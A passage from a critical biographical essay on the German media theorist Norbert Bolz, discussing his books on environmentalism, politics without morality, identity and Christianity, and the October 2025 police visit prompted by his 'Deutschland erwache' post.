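The two books are also hard to reconcile. In 2002 Bolz had no objection to companies relieving people of the work of deciding who they were, but in 2010 he objected to the state relieving them of other decisions. He could point out that taxpayers can't opt out of the welfare state the way customers can leave a shop, but this difference in compulsion doesn't explain why dependence on the state should be bad for people's character when dependence on companies is civilising.

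### Does Bolz keep writing the same book?

Wolfgang Ullrich, an art historian who has also written about consumer culture, complains that Bolz seems to rewrite one text year after year. In 2002, Friebe had already found the consumerist manifesto full of commonplaces and of ideas that Bolz had developed at length elsewhere. For example, the passage on subcultures inside the mainstream repeats the idea in the title of an earlier book, *Die Konformisten des Andersseins* (1999), "the conformists of being different". London Speaker Bureau, by contrast, says that critics accuse Bolz of being intellectually unpredictable.

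Bolz's books from these years cover varied subjects. *Die Helden der Familie* (2006) is about what has become of the family in modern society. In *Das Wissen der Religion* (2008), he considers religion from the position of someone who is, in Max Weber's phrase, religiously unmusical. *Zurück zu Luther* (2016), published shortly before the 500th anniversary of the Reformation, calls for a return to Luther. He also continued to write about media, publishing *Das ABC der Medien* in 2007.

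Ullrich's charge fits the structure of the arguments described here better than their subjects, because a reader who knows one can guess how the next will begin. In each, modern life overburdens people and something else compensates. In Bolz's argument about the media, as TU Berlin reported it in 2003, technology changes too fast for people, so they need a human counterweight, such as the book. In the manifesto, people have lost the certainties of religion and find a substitute in brands. In the book on freedom, they have to run their own lives and turn to the state for relief.

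The ending is harder to guess, because Bolz welcomes the substitute in the first two cases and deplores it in the third. So he was reusing one explanation rather than writing one text, and his judgement of the results depended more on his politics than on the explanation. Reusing a theory is no fault in a scholar. Luhmann applied his to law, art and love, but he changed his concepts as he went along, while Bolz's short books mostly apply ideas he already had.

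### The Economic Council and retirement

His politics also brought him a seat on the scientific advisory board of the Economic Council of the CDU, Germany's main centre-right party. London Speaker Bureau lists him as a member but doesn't say when he joined. The Council is a business association close to the party but not part of it. It campaigns for free markets and against the growth of the welfare state, so the views in *Die ungeliebte Freiheit* would have been welcome there. His seat shows that he and the Council were sympathetic to each other, but it isn't evidence that he influenced what the CDU did in government.

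Bolz retired in the summer of 2018, a few months after he turned 65. He very likely retired on a civil servant's pension and did not become an emeritus in the legal sense. Newspapers often call any retired professor an emeritus, but under German law an emeritus is released from teaching duties and otherwise keeps the legal standing of a professor. The agency uses the word *Pensionierung*, which means retirement on a pension. The German states had also largely stopped granting emeritus rights to newly appointed professors around 1980, and Bolz got his first chair in 1992.

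## Columnist and public commentator since 2018

Bolz wrote for newspapers throughout his years at TU Berlin and continued as a freelance writer after retiring. He writes a column for Die Welt, a conservative national daily owned by Axel Springer. It isn't clear when the column began, but he had it by the autumn of 2025. Böllinger (2025) introduces him as a Welt columnist in *„Das ist verrückt“*, published in Multipolar, a magazine sharply critical of the German authorities. He also comments on X, and in June 2021 he was a guest on Unter den Linden, a political talk show on the public channel Phoenix. A brief search found no text or interview by Bolz on artificial intelligence from 2023 to 2026. The search didn't cover digital platforms as a topic, and he may have published on either subject.

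The arguments of these years are easiest to follow in his books, of which he has published at least five since 2020.

### The green movement as a religion

*Die Avantgarde der Angst* (2020), "the avant-garde of fear", is a 191-page essay on environmentalism. The title refers to the Germans, who in Bolz's view lead the world in fear. The opening chapter is called "The political theology of the green movement". "Political theology" is Schmitt's term, and Bolz had learned in Taubes's circle to look for religious ideas in political ones.

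In *Die Avantgarde der Angst*, Bolz argues that the green movement fills a need that religion has left behind. He thinks people in rich and largely godless societies still feel guilty and expect disaster, but the Christian churches now do little to address these feelings. In his account, the green movement treats nature as sacred and technology as sacrilege, and it offers citizens small rites of atonement, such as sorting rubbish. The publisher's summary, Matthes & Seitz Berlin's *The Avant-garde of Fear* (2020), calls the result a collective religion of fear.

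Bolz also traces the movement to the radicals of the 1960s and 1970s, who were waiting for the classless society. When it didn't come, he argues, the left still expected a great turning point, but one that would bring ruin instead of salvation. Nature took the place of the exploited proletariat. He thinks the idea of an imminent end attracts people partly because it lets them believe that the decisive event of history will happen in their lifetime. He calls this span *Lebensfrist*, which recalls Taubes's *Zeit heißt Frist*. Bolz gives the Greens a religious ancestry to make them look deluded, whereas Taubes had done the same for the left to dignify it.

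Bolz's main example is the philosopher Hans Jonas, who published *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* ("The Imperative of Responsibility") in 1979. Jonas recommended a "heuristic of fear", meaning that people should be guided by the worst a technology might do. He also thought that a society that had abolished its taboos should voluntarily adopt new ones. Bolz reads this as the old fear of God turned into humanity's fear of itself. He asks who is supposed to decide which scientific questions are legitimate. Jonas had ruled that there was no genuine interest in taking cloning research further. Bolz admits that most people would agree, but he expects such rulings nearly always to end in a ban on thinking.

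Bolz then turns to the precautionary principle, dividing society into *Macher* (doers) and *Mahner* (warners). The doers say that people can only assess the risks of a new technology by getting involved with it. The warners want proof in advance that it can be controlled, which reverses the burden of proof. Bolz quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's summary of their position: do nothing for the first time. For Bolz, modern rationality means calculating with probabilities, so that people accept a small chance of harm in return for a benefit and compare one danger with another. He argues that people stop calculating when they vividly picture a catastrophe, and writes that the word "catastrophe" means "I don't want to calculate".

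His best example is Germany's reaction to the 2011 Fukushima accident. The government closed eight reactors within months, and coal and gas replaced part of their output. Pollution from coal kills people every year, while radiation from Fukushima killed very few, if any. Anyone comparing the two risks would have had good reason to close coal plants first.

His other examples are less convincing. He says that in 2001 just ten confirmed cases of BSE, or mad cow disease, caused a crisis that forced two ministers to resign. But Germany had only just begun testing cattle on a large scale, and by the end of that year vets had confirmed more than a hundred cases. In Britain the disease had already killed dozens of people. He also recalls that after Chernobyl the world seemed to end in Freiburg while life went on a few kilometres away in France. But in May 1986 the French agriculture ministry had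 falsely announced that distance had spared the country all fallout, so the French were calm partly because their government had misinformed them.

Bolz's attack on the precautionary principle also conflates two versions of it. The United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992 states that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version allows people to act before they are sure, but they must calculate whether the measures are cost-effective. The other version forbids anything that has not been proved harmless. Schelling's joke is a strong objection to this second version, since nobody can prove that a new thing is harmless, but it doesn't apply to the first. Calculation can itself favor precaution, as when a householder insures against an unlikely fire because the loss would be ruinous.

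Tracing a belief to religious origins also doesn't show that it is false. The German philosopher Hans Blumenberg made a related point in *Die Legitimität der Neuzeit* ("The Legitimacy of the Modern Age", 1966), where he objected to writers who treated modern ideas such as progress as stolen Christian property and thought this discredited them. Bolz evidently knows the book, because he writes that the legitimacy of technology is the legitimacy of the modern age. He sides with Blumenberg in defending technology, but his argument about ecology uses the method Blumenberg attacked.

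In the chapter, Bolz does answer readers who would point to the science. He writes that measurements show how much fine dust is in the air, but not where the critical value lies. People set that value, and they could raise it. He is right that people set limits, including the target of keeping global warming below two degrees. But physics determines how much a given amount of carbon dioxide warms the planet, regardless of how frightened Germans are.

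### Politics without morality

The title of *Keine Macht der Moral!* (2021), "no power to morality", plays on a German anti-drugs slogan. According to Matthes & Seitz Berlin's *No power of morals!* (2021), the 175-page essay supplies the theory behind the book on fear. In it, Bolz describes politics as a battlefield of conflicting interests, where good and bad are at best negotiable. He places himself in the tradition of raison d'état, the doctrine that statesmen must judge by what the state needs, and traces it from Machiavelli to Max Weber. He accuses protest movements and campaigning organisations of making political questions emotional and moral, and of despising realpolitik.

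The publisher calls the harm "de-differentiation", a term from systems theory. Luhmann thought that modern society depends on keeping different standards separate. Judges ask whether an act is legal, and scientists ask whether a statement is true. Democratic politics depends on the difference between government and opposition, and voters must be able to make the two trade places. If each side regards the other as evil, handing over power after a lost election starts to look like a betrayal. Luhmann therefore wanted the parties to keep moral contempt out of their rivalry. The danger is well illustrated by the crowd that stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, believing it was preventing a great wrong.

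The campaign against the slave trade is harder to reconcile with Bolz's view. British abolitionists in the late eighteenth century used the methods he objects to. They printed a diagram of a ship packed with captives, stopped eating sugar, and told Parliament that the trade was a sin. Keeping morality out of politics tends to favour people who are already represented. The slave trade was a large economic interest, and the people it enslaved had no vote and no seat in Parliament, so members negotiating only between the interests represented there would have had little reason to end it.

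Weber's work also supports Bolz only in part. Weber contrasted an ethic of conviction, which considers only whether an act is right in itself, with an ethic of responsibility, which holds politicians to account for the foreseeable results of what they do. In 2020 Bolz had praised the ethic of responsibility as a matter of political judgement and maturity. But it is still an ethic, and Weber ended his lecture on politics by saying that the two complement each other. His argument supports a warning against moralists who ignore consequences. Bolz could easily defend that warning, which wouldn't apply to abolitionists who counted votes, but it doesn't justify his subtitle's claim to take politics "beyond good and evil".

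### The old white man and the return to normality

Bolz turned from the environment to disputes over identity in his next book, *Der alte weiße Mann* (2023). The title is a phrase used in Germany and elsewhere for a privileged person who doesn't see his privilege. According to the summary in Langen Müller Verlag's *The old white man*, Bolz calls this man a scapegoat and the central symbolic figure of a cultural civil war. In his reading, "old" stands for tradition and experience, "white" for European rationality and the technical control of nature, and "man" for courage, risk and self-assertion. He therefore sees an attack on the foundations of the Western world, in which the men themselves are incidental.

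Bolz has a point about scapegoats, since the phrase "old white men" does dismiss a person's argument by naming his age, skin and sex, none of which he chose. His translation of the three words is riskier. Someone who believes that reason is universal would say that it has no colour, and that courage isn't male. If "white" stands for rationality, Bolz has accepted a link between ways of thinking and groups of people that he should want to break. He could reply that he is only explaining what the insult means to those who use it. But most people who complain about old white men are complaining about who holds power, and they can do so without objecting to science.

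*Zurück zur Normalität* ("back to normality") followed on 24 June 2025. According to the publisher's blurb in jpc's *Zurück zur Normalität* (2025), an online shop's page for the 256-page book, bourgeois society is under attack from two sides. On one side, "wokeness" reverses the relation between the normal and the pathological, so that society has to recognise what it once considered a neurosis as a self-determined way of life. This absolute tolerance becomes intolerance towards traditional ways of living. On the other side, politicians and the media reverse the relation between the normal and the extreme, and see catastrophes everywhere. This second part returns to the argument of 2020, now with the pandemic as an example, and gives some support to Ullrich's complaint that Bolz keeps rewriting one text. Bolz's optimism is new, however. He sees signs of a sceptical generation and expects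 that wokeness will turn out to have provoked a rebirth of middle-class life.

The word "normal" can mean what most people do or what people ought to do, and the argument depends on both meanings. Doctors once classed homosexuality as an illness, and West Germany punished sex between men until 1969. Both practices were normal in the first sense, but few people today would call them normal in the second. The blurb ends with the hope of a return to a "moral normality" that goes without saying, which is surprising because Bolz had denied morality any power four years earlier. He might distinguish the morals people live by from the morals they use against opponents. That distinction is real, but a morality goes without saying only for the people it suits, and the others will look like moralisers when they have to raise the matter.

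In the same year he published a quite different book, *Christentum ohne Christenheit* ("Christianity without Christendom"), a 142-page essay that returns to Taubes's favourite author, the Apostle Paul. According to Matthes & Seitz Berlin's *Christianity Without Christendom* (2025), Bolz credits Paul with inventing Christianity as a force in world history through his "word of the cross", the message that God saved the world through a man who died a criminal's death. Christianity then set off the secularisation that has been dissolving it. Bolz blames the churches for completing their own decline by giving up dogma, adapting to the times and taking up politics. He doesn't try to defend Christianity, because he thinks people who feel they must defend it have never believed.

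In this account, Paul's message challenges and reverses every system of values, but in his other book of 2025 Bolz complains about people who turn values upside down. Luther, whom Bolz wrote about in 2016, offers a way to reconcile the two books because he separated the kingdom of faith from worldly government. The cross can then overturn everything in a believer's heart while the state and the family stay as they are. Taubes wouldn't have accepted this, because he read Paul as a political thinker whose message attacked the authority of Rome.

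### The police visit of October 2025

In January 2024 the left-wing daily taz ran a piece about a campaign to ban the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) and a petition against Björn Höcke, its leader in Thuringia. The headline ended with "Deutschland erwacht" ("Germany is awakening"). Bolz replied on X that "Deutschland erwache!" was a good translation of "woke". "Woke" means awakened, and by changing one letter of the headline he had turned it into a Nazi party slogan, "Germany, awake". He was suggesting that the paper had come embarrassingly close to the slogan.

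Section 86a of the German criminal code forbids the public use of symbols of unconstitutional organisations, including their slogans. The penalty is a fine or up to three years in prison. The law exempts uses that serve art, scholarship, teaching, reporting or similar purposes.

Police came to Bolz's home with a search warrant on the morning of 23 October 2025 but did not search it, so the headline of Brussels Signal's *Berlin police raid prominent writer's home over old post mocking wokeness* (2025) is misleading. The most reliable account is *Meinungsfreiheit unter Druck?* (Vallendar, 2025), in which the justice department of the Berlin Senate, the city's government, answered 25 questions from an AfD member of the state parliament on 13 November. The Federal Criminal Police Office had passed on a report about the post. Berlin's prosecutors saw grounds for suspicion under section 86a and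 applied for the warrant, which the Tiergarten district court issued. The warrant let Bolz avert the search by allowing officers to look at his profile and photograph it, so they searched no rooms and took no devices.

The prosecutors had the taz article in their file, so they knew what the joke referred to. They relied on decisions of Berlin's highest criminal court, the Kammergericht, most recently from 2024. Under these decisions, someone who uses a Nazi symbol escapes punishment only if a critical stance is "eindeutig erkennbar" (clearly recognisable). The 2024 decision was probably the one against CJ Hopkins, an American satirist in Berlin who had posted a picture of a medical mask with a swastika showing through it. Böllinger reports that the first judge acquitted Hopkins because a minute's thought made his distance from Nazism obvious. The Kammergericht disagreed and convicted him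 because he had criticised only the pandemic measures, not Nazism.

Bolz's post raises the same difficulty. His target was taz and wokeness, and he said nothing against the Nazis. Yet the joke works only if readers find the slogan repellent; otherwise the comparison would be a compliment. The constitutional lawyer Dietrich Murswiek, as quoted by Böllinger, argued similarly in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung that Bolz had used the slogan to criticise totalitarian tendencies and that prosecution was a clear violation of free speech. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung wrote that the joke surely fell under the law's "similar purposes".

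People outside the right also objected to the search. Vallendar wrote in one of the questions that politicians from the liberal FDP and the Greens, as well as taz editors, had called it disproportionate or doubtful under the rule of law. As an AfD politician, Vallendar had an interest in saying so, and the Senate declined to comment, but Welt also reported that taz, the target of the joke, had criticised the search.

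Bolz told the tabloid Bild he had the impression that the police visit was meant to intimidate. He said everyone was supposed to see the police arrive, and that they had nothing to establish because the post was obviously his and he would never have denied it. According to Welt, the officers advised him to be more careful in future. The Senate responded to criticism that the action was disproportionate by pointing to the clause that had spared him a search, and noted that the law doesn't require a hearing beforehand.

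A later case shows that a milder course was possible. *Meinungsfreiheit erneut unter Druck?* (Vallendar, 2026) contains the Senate's March 2026 answer about the historian Rainer Zitelmann, who had posted a picture of Hitler with a swastika armband beside one of Putin, as a warning against appeasement. The police let Zitelmann respond in writing before they sent the file to the prosecutors, and nobody searched his home. A letter to Bolz would probably have settled whose post it was, which makes the visit look excessive, though it doesn't prove that anyone intended to frighten him. Berlin's prosecutors opened 3,505 such investigations under section 86a in 2024, about twice as many as in 2020, and the Senate links the rise to the conflict over Gaza. Officials don't count how many of them involve a search.

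By mid-November 2025 Bolz had not challenged the warrant in court. Vallendar mentioned his case again in March 2026 but did not say whether prosecutors had charged him or dropped the matter, and the outcome remains unclear.
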